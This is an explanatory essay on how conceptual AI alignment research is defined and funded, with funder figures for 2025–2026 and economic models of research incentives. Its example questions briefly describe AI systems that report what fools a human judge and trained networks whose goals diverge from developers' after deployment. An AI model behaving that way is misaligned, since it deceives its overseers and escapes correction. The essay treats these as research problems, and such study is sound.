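# Funding conceptual AI alignment research

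## What conceptual alignment research is and who pays for it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They train a large neural network on data and feedback until it behaves well on the cases they check, but they understand only part of what it has learned. A network can pass every check and still have learned something other than what its developers wanted. This is often a nuisance in today's systems, but in systems much more capable than people it could be a disaster that nobody can correct afterwards. That prospect motivates much of the field.

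Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI systems. Others do conceptual work on questions that come before any experiment, such as what the problem is, whether words like "agent" and "goal" stand for anything definite, and whether a method that works on today's systems could work on much stronger ones. Donors, companies and governments pay for some of this work, but they have no agreed way of telling whether it succeeded. A funder who rewards only countable results may end up funding very little of it.

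### Where the line runs

The split got its name from adamShimi's 2021 Alignment Forum post, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. Shimi's conceptual research includes "deconfusion", or replacing a muddled notion (such as deception or power-seeking) with a clearer one, and looking for solutions to the problems this reveals. Applied research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields such as deep learning to alignment questions. Shimi meant to sort pieces of research, not people, and thought the field would fail with only one kind. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment non-profit, asked where to put software experiments on ideas far outside current machine learning. Shimi answered that the experiments were applied and the ideas behind them conceptual.

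Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) draws the line differently, classifying research by how people can evaluate it. Evaluators can judge some work simply by whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they can rely on experiments or check the mathematics. Conceptual research is work they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy, forecasting the far future and some political debate. The skills used to produce the work do not affect its classification. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the everyday sense, but it falls outside this category because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

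The two criteria usually agree, but not always. Shimi classed an essay on how the human brain comes to have values as applied because it uses neuroscience to study alignment, whereas Carlsmith's criterion would first require asking whether anyone could check the essay's conclusions. Carlsmith's criterion is more useful for funders because their difficulty is evaluating the work. Conceptual alignment research, then, is alignment work whose value can't be settled mainly by experiment or formal proof, such as defining a problem or arguing that a method will or will not scale. Empirical alignment research is work that researchers test through experiments on existing AI systems.

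A piece of work can change category over time. Carlsmith points out that some hypotheses about deceptive models were pure theory when first proposed, but researchers can now test them. The category depends on whether a test exists by the time somebody has to evaluate the work, and a funder has to do that early.

Carlsmith reports that some people in the field think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Carlsmith assumes that a safe superintelligence would require a good deal of it, but is cautiously optimistic that a nearer goal, an AI that does alignment research safely and as well as the best humans, won't require major conceptual advances. If that is right, much of the conceptual work could wait until AIs can do it. But this is far from certain, and Carlsmith leaves open that even the nearer goal will need purely conceptual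 advances.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the case of mathematics

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a finer distinction, placing individual research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ over the result. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, even though they find it hard to specify the criteria. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement of them is systematically flawed, and the paper calls these tasks hard to supervise.

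Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks because researchers often cannot directly test what they want to know. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one and score it on a benchmark, but they cannot release a powerful model just to see whether it does something terrible. They have to use a measurable proxy, such as a test of honesty, a probe of the network's internals, or a trial on a weaker and safer model. Judging how well the results apply to the real question is a fuzzy task, so even empirical alignment research contains fuzzy tasks. In automated "red teaming", for example, AI agents attack a model to find its faults, but a person or an AI still has to choose which behaviours to look for and decide how to interpret ambiguous transcripts.

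Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly that errors in such judgements will go undetected when AI systems do the research. But their hard-to-supervise tasks also include steering a whole body of research and dividing resources between its directions, which is roughly what a grantmaker does.

Mathematical theory is hard to place within these distinctions. Carlsmith groups mathematics with normal science because mathematicians have a strong record of telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. Yet Carlsmith's list of conceptual alignment research includes a 2016 attempt by Garrabrant and colleagues to formalize reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical statements that a reasoner has not had time to prove or refute. Both classifications fit the paper, which sets out a standard that a good reasoner should meet and proves that an algorithm can meet it. A referee can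 check the proof line by line, but no proof can establish that the standard is the right one or that it is relevant to a neural network trained on internet text.

The defence of such work is therefore itself a conceptual argument, which the theorems do not settle. Bensinger gave MIRI's version in the discussion under adamShimi's post. MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one might aim an AI at an intended target and had immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals. They did not expect the solutions to look like an AI design, but they thought that people confused about such basic matters were in a poor position to find a good one, much as someone unsure whether a computer could play chess at all would be in a poor position to build a chess program. adamShimi worried in reply that a formalization looks so much more serious than the intuition beneath it that people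 forget the intuition was what they cared about. This is a practical risk for funders, who can easily credit a theorem for being correct even when it is irrelevant.

### Three conceptual questions

Some examples may help to show what a funder would be buying.

The first example is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a network guards a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief tampers with a camera so that the picture looks normal, but the network's internal calculations register the tampering. Its developers want it to report the theft. In training, however, they can reward only answers that look right to them, so they may well end up with a network that describes what a human viewer would believe. A solution would include a training method and an argument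 that the method favours the true report even when the human judge is fooled. Other researchers would then test the argument by trying to invent cases in which the method fails. If they found none for a long time, that would be some evidence for the argument, though it is hard to quantify how much.

One question in conceptual alignment research is what an agent is. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals, and it is unclear which systems do. Candidates include a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees and a language model that writes a plan when a user asks for one. Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an agent is a system that would have adapted its behaviour if its actions had affected the world differently. A good definition sorts the clear cases correctly and gives investigators something to look for in the unclear ones. It should also pick out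 the property that makes agents dangerous. Experts can disagree indefinitely about whether a definition does this, even if they agree on everything else.

The question of when good behaviour in training carries over to deployment is the closest to experimental work. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained network might learn to search for ways of reaching some goal, and that this goal could match the developers' goal throughout training but differ from it later. An answer would specify which kinds of training, over what range of situations, produce a system whose behaviour holds up under changes of a given size. Experimenters already test parts of this on current models, but applying their results to a much more capable model still depends on an argument that the relevant features stay the same.

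### Four ways to pay

Funders have four main instruments for supporting work like this.

- A project grant is money for a described piece of work, which the funder chooses on a written proposal, usually with the help of peer reviewers.
- An investigator award gives a person several years of flexible money and leaves that person free to change topic.
- A prize pays for results: an inducement prize promises a reward in advance for solving a stated problem, and a recognition prize rewards work that somebody has already done.
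- A dedicated organization employs researchers directly, either as a lasting institute or as a focused research organization, a non-profit team with a limited life and a defined technical goal that neither universities nor companies would pursue.

Funders also combine these. They often give a dedicated organization general support, which is a grant it can spend on whatever it judges best.

### Who pays at the end of 2026

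The companies that build the most capable AI do a good deal of alignment research at their own expense, and they don't publish how much they spend on it in total. Commercial value partly influences which topics they choose. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) in-house because that research has for-profit value as well as a public benefit. Much empirical work has both, but the commercial value of a definition of agency, or of an argument that the company's main safety method will fail at scale, is harder to see. *GiveWell for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a related explanation for why the non-profits it surveyed did so much theory: experiments at the frontier need so much computing power that for-profit companies are better placed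 to host them. The survey was small, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that conceptual work depends on outside money more than empirical work does.

Most of the outside money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the places where they work), with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

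Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gathers figures for philanthropic funders in general. Manifund, which runs a public grantmaking platform, describes many of the figures as best guesses.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | no |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | no |
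| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | no |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | no |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund together | about $7M | about $33M | yes |

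The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, against about $566 million for 2025. The true figure for 2026 is probably lower, partly because some money is counted twice when one fund gives through another. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers other causes. As of 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June as nearly final. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is $409 million, higher than Coefficient's own $351 million, because Manifund also counts a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

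The last column matters to anyone with an unusual idea, because funds that take general applications account for about $142 million of the expected money, or less than 8%. Coefficient issues calls for particular kinds of work, but it finds most of its grants through its own research, as do most of the other large funders. A theorist whom none of them has noticed can therefore apply for much less money than the total.

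Governments make up the rest. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026, credits the UK AI Security Institute and its predecessor with about $159 million, which includes the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for outside researchers. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency follows with $74 million, Canada's AI safety institute with $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation with $20 million and Australia's institute with $19.7 million. The dataset's government entries for all years sum to about $339 million, which is less than Coefficient reports for 2025 alone. Its conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 therefore looks wrong for 2025 and 2026, because its annual totals for donors stop at 2024 and miss the recent surge.

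### How much of it goes to conceptual work

No public source supports a good estimate of how much funding goes to conceptual alignment research. Manifund's database of individual grants, Trace, is not reliable enough to separate conceptual grants from empirical ones. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, that the labels may be inaccurate, and that some of the fund totals are guesses.

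In the dataset behind *A genealogy of AI safety*, the category "foundations and strategy" makes up 6% of the events recorded for 2024 to 2026, such as the founding of an organization or the publication of a paper. The author cautions that the number of events reflects how much was collected, not how much happened. The category is also a poor match for conceptual research. It includes forecasting, while scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge) is filed under technical safety, although Carlsmith treats the early papers on it as conceptual. The dataset's funding figures by topic don't help either. They show only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, one of the busiest areas in the field, so a great deal must be missing.

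One can find only individual grants and small funds. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. According to Manifund, the fund's first round paid $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has given another $75,000 in prizes for existing work. ILIAD, which funds foundational alignment research, does not publish its grant sizes. These sums are tiny beside $1.85 billion, but Coefficient has made larger grants. It has given $10 million towards an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. The Resolution grant alone equals about a sixth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, so any estimate of the conceptual share would change by many percentage points depending on how one classified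 it.

### Money from the AI share listings

The sums could soon grow a lot, because people who own shares in AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that Coefficient funds, puts total philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. Its figure for 2017 is about $9 million, which must exclude the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI that year.

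Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported a record valuation of $1.5 trillion on the company's debut. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many of its 5,300 employees may also give, and the company matches their gifts of shares, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

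Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. Stockholders had not yet approved the plan when Anthropic announced it in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money. The example Anthropic develops is help for workers displaced by AI. Conceptual alignment research may receive some of the money, but nothing public so far suggests that it will.

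Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, used that estimate in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He assumed that donors would spend 10% of those assets a year, or about $40 billion. That total covers every cause from malaria to animal welfare, but 1% of it would be around $400 million a year, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Berger added that the donors are individuals who have yet to decide, so nobody really knows how much they will give.

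Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. A fall in AI shares would then shrink the budgets of the people who study AI's dangers. Conceptual research may also legitimately conclude that the leading approach to alignment cannot work, and a donor who still holds AI shares stands to lose from that conclusion. Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient says that by default it donates any equity from its investments in AI companies to a malaria charity. Donors can also avoid most of the problem by selling their shares before giving.

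The main constraint on funding may currently be the number of people who can decide where the money should go. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient who posts as lukeprog (2026), wrote in May that dozens of philanthropists hoped to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that most of it was waiting on a very small number of advisers. Muehlhauser expected that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that grantmakers were the bottleneck. Alexander could name five organizations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient did not just fund them. Muehlhauser replied that extra money for good organizations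 might still fall below Coefficient's bar, and that its limited staff time would mostly go to working out what the field lacks and finding founders to build it. The team had closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for that work.

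## How rewarding measured results changes what researchers do

A grantmaker with a large budget and little time will reasonably look at what applicants have already produced, such as papers, benchmark scores and released code. But once researchers learn that these things bring in the next grant, they will produce more of them and spend less time on other work. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this leaves the funder worse off. Their models are simple and mostly describe firms, but the arithmetic can be checked by hand, and experimenters have tested parts of the models.

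### One researcher, two kinds of work

The standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a principal-agent model, a principal pays an agent for work they cannot fully observe, and the economist looks for the contract that gets the best results. In most earlier models the agent had a single task, so pay affected only how hard the agent worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, so that pay also affected how the agent divided attention among them. Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

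In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a private cost for the total. The principal sees noisy signals of some of these efforts and pays a fixed sum plus a rate on each signal. The agent adds effort to a task until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra pay it brings. If work on one task makes work on another more tiring, raising the rate on the first draws effort away from the second.

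A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher puts effort x into work the funder can measure, such as experiments with a clear score, and effort y into work it can't, such as clarifying what the experiments are supposed to show. The effort costs the researcher x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2, where the last term makes the two kinds of work compete. The researcher cares about the field and values each unit of either kind at 1. The funder adds a bonus of a for each unit of x. The researcher then chooses x and y to make (1 + a)x + y, minus the cost, as large as possible. This requires

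x + y/2 = 1 + a and y + x/2 = 1,

which gives x = 0.67 + 1.33a and y = 0.67 − 0.67a.

Without a bonus, the researcher does 0.67 units each of x, the measured work, and y, the unmeasured work. A bonus of 1 raises x to 2 and reduces y to zero, so total effort rises from 1.33 to 2. But if the funder values x at 1 and y at 3 per unit, the total value of the work falls from 2.67 to 2, even before the funder pays the bonus. If the funder values both at 1, it rises from 1.33 to 2. The value stays the same if a unit of y is worth twice a unit of x, so the case against the bonus depends on the unmeasured work being considerably more valuable. Someone who thinks conceptual alignment research is basically irrelevant would not accept that premise.

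Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus can be zero even when the measure of x is perfectly reliable, because y has no measure at all. In their example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure care or good advice. If the job is worthless without care, and the builder can move effort freely between speed and care, the best contract is a flat fee. They suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time.

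The two kinds of work may also help each other. If the last term of the cost is −xy/2 instead, the solution becomes x = 2 + 1.33a and y = 2 + 0.67a, and the bonus increases both. Some alignment research is probably like this. A person who spends months running experiments on deceptive models may well end up with a clearer idea of what deception is. But a researcher's hours are limited, and someone who has to deliver a benchmark result by March may put off asking whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

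Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose dividing the work between people. In their model, when two equally able workers share many tasks, the best arrangement gives the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hardest to measure to the other. A funder could likewise pay one group by results and give another a fixed salary for conceptual work. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and in alignment they often can't, since even empirical projects include tasks that are hard to measure.

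### Goodhart's law

The same example illustrates Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart originally argued in the 1970s, in the context of monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government relies on them for control. In the example, x and y are equal before the bonus, so a funder who counts x also learns y. After a bonus of 1, x has tripled and y has fallen to zero, but a funder who still trusted the old relationship would conclude that y had tripled too.

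The researcher in this example honestly produced two units of x, so an audit would find nothing wrong and wouldn't restore the work the researcher has stopped doing. Cheating is a further problem, which audits can catch. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

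### Paying people to try something new

In the multitask model, the researcher chooses how to spend effort only once, so the model leaves out what a researcher learns by trying. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) includes this learning in a principal-agent model where the agent can shirk, use a well-known method (exploitation) or try a new one with unknown odds of success (exploration).

Suppose there are two periods, and a known method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds 20% of the time. The new method's chance of success on the first try is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, slightly worse than the known method's. But a success is evidence that the new method is good, and raises its chance of succeeding again to 0.725. After a failure, the researcher can return to the known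 method. The expected number of successes in the second period is then 0.48 × 0.725 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.608. Trying the new method first lowers the expected number of successes by 0.02 in the first period and raises it by 0.108 in the second, and with more periods the gain would recur.

A funder can easily discourage exploration. If it renews the grant only after an early success, the known method offers a 0.50 chance of renewal and the new one 0.48, so a researcher who mainly wants to keep the post will choose the known method. If the funder guarantees both periods and rewards success in the second, trying the new method first gives a 0.608 chance of that success, compared with 0.5 for the known method, so the researcher explores.

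In this example, though, a researcher who cares only about the number of successes would still explore despite the threat of non-renewal, because exploring yields 0.83 expected successes and the known method yields 0.75. The threat would change the choice only for a researcher who valued keeping the post, for its own sake, as much as about four successes. It discourages long shots more. Suppose a new idea has a one-in-four chance of early success and, if it succeeds, will work 90% of the time in each of five later periods. With guaranteed funding, trying it first yields 3.25 expected successes and the known method yields 3. If an early failure ends the grant, the new idea yields 1.375 and the known method 1.75, so even a researcher who cares only about successes will choose the known method.

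Manso looked for the cheapest contract that would make an agent explore when the principal sees only successes and failures. The contract pays nothing for early success, because that would encourage the agent to use the known method. It pays for success at the end, so an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is a long shot, the contract may even have to pay for early failure. The payments follow this pattern because the principal has to infer from the results whether the agent tried something new. In the two-period example, an agent who explores is 1.39 times as likely to succeed twice as one who uses the known method, so two successes are evidence of exploring. For the long shot, early failure is better evidence, because exploring makes it 1.5 times as likely and makes two successes less likely.

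All this requires the funder to make a promise and keep it. Manso shows that short contracts work as well as a long one for getting people to repeat a known method, but they make it more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get people to explore. Such promises are hard to believe. Manso cites a Bank of America team that was supposed to experiment in selected branches, with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. Its leader explained that the team was still trying to win over the rest of the bank and feared too many failures would prevent that.

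### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, with 379 participants across all their experiments. In the main experiment, each participant ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. Participants got a letter in which the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and admitted to never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so a participant who moved there would usually lose money at first.

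Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. The "exploration" contract paid nothing for profits made in the first ten periods and half of the profits made after that.

| Contract | What it paid | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs (50 cents) a period | 60% | 60% |
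| Pay for performance | Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration | Half of profits in periods 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration with a threat | The same, but play stopped after period 10 if profits were under 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| Threat with a payoff | The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone stopped | 59% | 65% |

The exploration contract also produced the highest average profit, at 111 francs a period, compared with 102 under the fixed wage and 96 under pay for performance. The difference between the fixed wage and pay for performance is less certain than the other differences. For the final location, it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

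The most striking result for a funder is that the threat cut exploration by almost half, even though the rest of the contract was the same. Participants could reach 800 francs by following the old manager's recipe, so in practice it was those who explored who faced the threat. The payoff for people whose stands closed seems to have offset some of the threat's effect. But the last two figures in the final column leave out anyone whose stand had closed, and when Ederer and Manso counted everybody's location at period ten, the payoff's benefit was no longer significant.

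Running a lemonade stand for an hour is very different from doing research. The computer also reported the exact profit after every period, which makes this a crisp task. The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to early penalties for exploring, but it can't show what happens when nobody can tell whether the exploration worked. The closest evidence on working scientists compares Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with biologists on ordinary government grants.

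### Under the streetlight

Researchers can also crowd into areas that are easier to search, even when they get no bonus for doing so. This is called the "streetlight effect", after a joke about a drunk who looks for a lost wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) showed how rational people can end up doing much the same.

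In their model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two periods. Everyone sees the results after the first period, and people who choose the same project each get its full value. One of their cases has five people and five projects, each worth 15 with probability 0.2, 6 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If nobody knows any project's value at the start, each person tries a different one. They earn 3.6 each on average in the first period, then all move to the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, for a total of 14.6 each. If everyone instead learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6, trying an unknown project would lower a person's average earnings by 2.4 in the first period and raise them by only 1.8 in the second. So all five choose the known project twice and earn 12 each, and nobody finds a project worth 15, even though each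 of them would gain if the others explored.

The experiment, run online from Vienna with 180 participants in groups of five over 720 rounds, represented the projects as five mountains hiding topazes, rubies or diamonds. In rounds with a diamond, players always found it when they had no initial information, but only 46% of the time when the experimenters revealed a ruby at the start. Revealing a ruby also reduced the share of the remaining mountains that players explored from 83% to 45%, and the group's earnings from 73% to 68% of the maximum. Revealing a topaz did no harm because players avoided it.

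The effect weakened when players had to compete for the gems. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, a revealed ruby still reduced exploration, though the fall in discoveries was only marginally significant. When only the first player to choose a mountain could profit from it, the effect disappeared. Sharing results freely and rewarding people who build on them may therefore increase the temptation to leave exploration to others.

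Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the search for the genetic causes of disease, using records on 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019. They used a database's evidence scores to rate each gene-disease link as weak, moderate or strong. For Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, for example, a moderately promising gene found in 1982 drew attention, and scientists did not find the real cause until 1999. Gardner syndrome, a genetic colon disorder, had only weak early leads, and scientists had found its cause by 1991.

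In the main sample, diseases whose best lead before 2000 was middling were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs came 1.7 years later. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 16 points, which is close to the paper's estimate for the diseases with the fewest investigators. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain. A middling early lead might mean that a disease has no strong genetic cause to find. The database's scores also depend partly on how many sources support a link, so a neglected gene is less likely to count as a breakthrough.

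To deal with the first problem, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists study a gene earlier if mice have it too. This produced far larger estimates, with a 60-point fall in breakthroughs and a 16-year delay. These estimates are hard to trust because the comparison group in this analysis included diseases that already had a breakthrough. A disease with many middling genes among those shared with mice may also have fewer strong ones.

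Some alignment researchers claim that their field suffers from a streetlight effect. If so, paying everyone a flat salary would not fix it, because people in this model avoid exploring even when nobody pays them for measured results. Most of the benefits of exploring go to other people, so a funder would have to pay for exploration deliberately.

### What the models take for granted

A flat salary works in the multitask model because people want to do some of the work anyway. If the researcher in the first example placed no value on either kind of work, a flat salary would buy nothing, while a bonus of 1 would buy one unit of measured work. Ederer and Manso found some signs of lower effort under a flat salary. Participants on a fixed wage spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 under the other two main contracts. They also split into two groups in their note-taking, with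 some recording everything and others nothing. Even so, they ended at the best location more often than participants paid for performance. Many people now in alignment probably care a great deal about the problem, but as funding grows, more are likely to come for the salary, which weakens the case for paying them without conditions.

Researchers' own preferences may also differ from the funder's. Suppose the researcher in the example values measured work at 2 instead of 1, because journals and hiring committees reward it or because a theorem is more satisfying to finish. This has the same effect as a bonus of 1, so the funder gets no y even when paying a flat salary. One remedy is to hire people on terms that make publications irrelevant to their next job, although few funders can promise that.

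The size of the response is uncertain too. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked researchers how they would use different hypothetical grants. Realistic design changes of around 15–30% shifted the probability of choosing particular research strategies by only one or two percentage points. This suggests that the worked examples, where a bonus eliminates a whole kind of work, may overstate the effect. But researchers in the survey could spend the money on any project, so the survey didn't test what happens when the next grant depends on countable results. It also asked only what existing researchers would do, and rewards can change a field by affecting who enters it and who stays.

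Manso's model assumes that somebody can recognize success, and this assumption is the hardest one for conceptual research to meet. The researcher has to know how the first period went in order to decide what to do next. Without that knowledge, exploration loses its advantage in the two-period example. Using the new method twice gives 0.96 expected successes, and trying it once before returning to the known method gives 0.98, while using the known method both times gives 1. The funder also has to recognize success at the end, or it has nothing to reward. If it uses citations instead, it only postpones the Goodhart problem. Manso adds that a principal who can partly observe what the agent is doing should base part of the pay on that. For a conceptual project, a funder might read drafts to judge whether the researcher is attempting the difficult question.

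Weak incentives can also protect people who aren't doing much, which is why Manso's results on dismissal are mixed. The threat of dismissal stops an agent from shirking but also pushes the agent towards known methods, so whether it helps depends on whether the agent is more tempted to shirk or to stick with those methods. To encourage exploration, a funder may have to commit to keeping some people whom it would later prefer to drop. Participants on Ederer and Manso's exploration contract worked about as hard in the ten unpaid periods as those who earned money from the start, presumably because they expected to use what they learned to earn the later reward.

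Mistaken work is harder to deal with than idleness, because a mistaken researcher may be working very hard. In Manso's model, the gain from exploring depends on researchers giving up the new method when it fails. A researcher who persists regardless averages 0.96 successes over the two periods, fewer than if the funder had never encouraged exploration. A failed experiment usually gives a fairly clear reason to give up, but a conceptual programme can go on for years without producing a result that its author would accept as a failure.

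## Whether alignment research has moved toward measurable work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory in the style of physics, thinks the streetlight effect has already taken over the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he claims that most AI safety researchers and activists work on problems because they are easy, when they should work on the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given, since arguing it against every research programme would take hundreds of pages, and tries to explain how it happened.

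### Selection and flinching

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, leave university and get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some toy results, which funders can see, so he stays.

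A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 80% of those working on easy problems stay in the field, compared with 40% of those working on hard ones. After three years, about 26 people remain on easy problems and three on hard ones. About 89% of those remaining then work on easy problems, even though nobody switched from a hard problem to an easy one.

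In the multitask model, by contrast, a bonus makes the same researcher shift effort from one kind of work to another. In Alice's case, a funder could keep her by paying her for longer. But by Wentworth's account she was right to stop, and exploration works only if people give up approaches that fail. Paying her for another three years would make sense only if she had a fair chance of finding a way to make progress that she could not find in a few months.

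Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. Carol, another newcomer, notices that a thief can make a problem undetectable by tampering with the sensors. She wonders whether a solution could avoid trusting the sensors at all, sees nowhere to start, and returns within seconds to something easier. She may later say that the easier version is a useful step, or that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't think about it again, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

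A longer grant would do little to help Carol. Wentworth would instead recruit different people, with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and let them form a community mostly separate from the current field. In his experience, such people can find ways to start on problems where others see none. He attributes the shortage of them to recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities.

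The selection explanation can be tested, because funders know whom they stopped paying and what those people had been working on. The flinching explanation is much harder to test, because any reason Carol gives for preferring the easier problem counts as a rationalization. Neither shows that conceptual research deserves more money. Wentworth concedes that under the selection model the easy problems could be the right ones to work on, and he doesn't claim that only theorists make progress on the hard ones.

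### Ngo's history of "pragmatic alignment"

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives more weight to the pull of the AI companies. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes the rise of "pragmatic alignment", by which Ngo means a community that justified its work by the expected effects on how AI turns out and almost never called out people who misused such arguments.

Around 2018 alignment researchers had three main proposals for scalable oversight, including debate. According to Ngo, the people behind them then spent their time on engineering that had little to do with the theory. This was work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest helped attract alignment researchers to WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet.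 Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards principled ways of checking what AI systems do, but "to a first approximation, this next thing never came".

Ngo relies on published papers, two books about the companies and personal memory, and readily attributes motives to people who would dispute them. Paul Christiano, for instance, has argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. Still, the broad sequence is fairly well documented: researchers proposed largely conceptual ways of supervising AI, then built systems whose quality people could rate.

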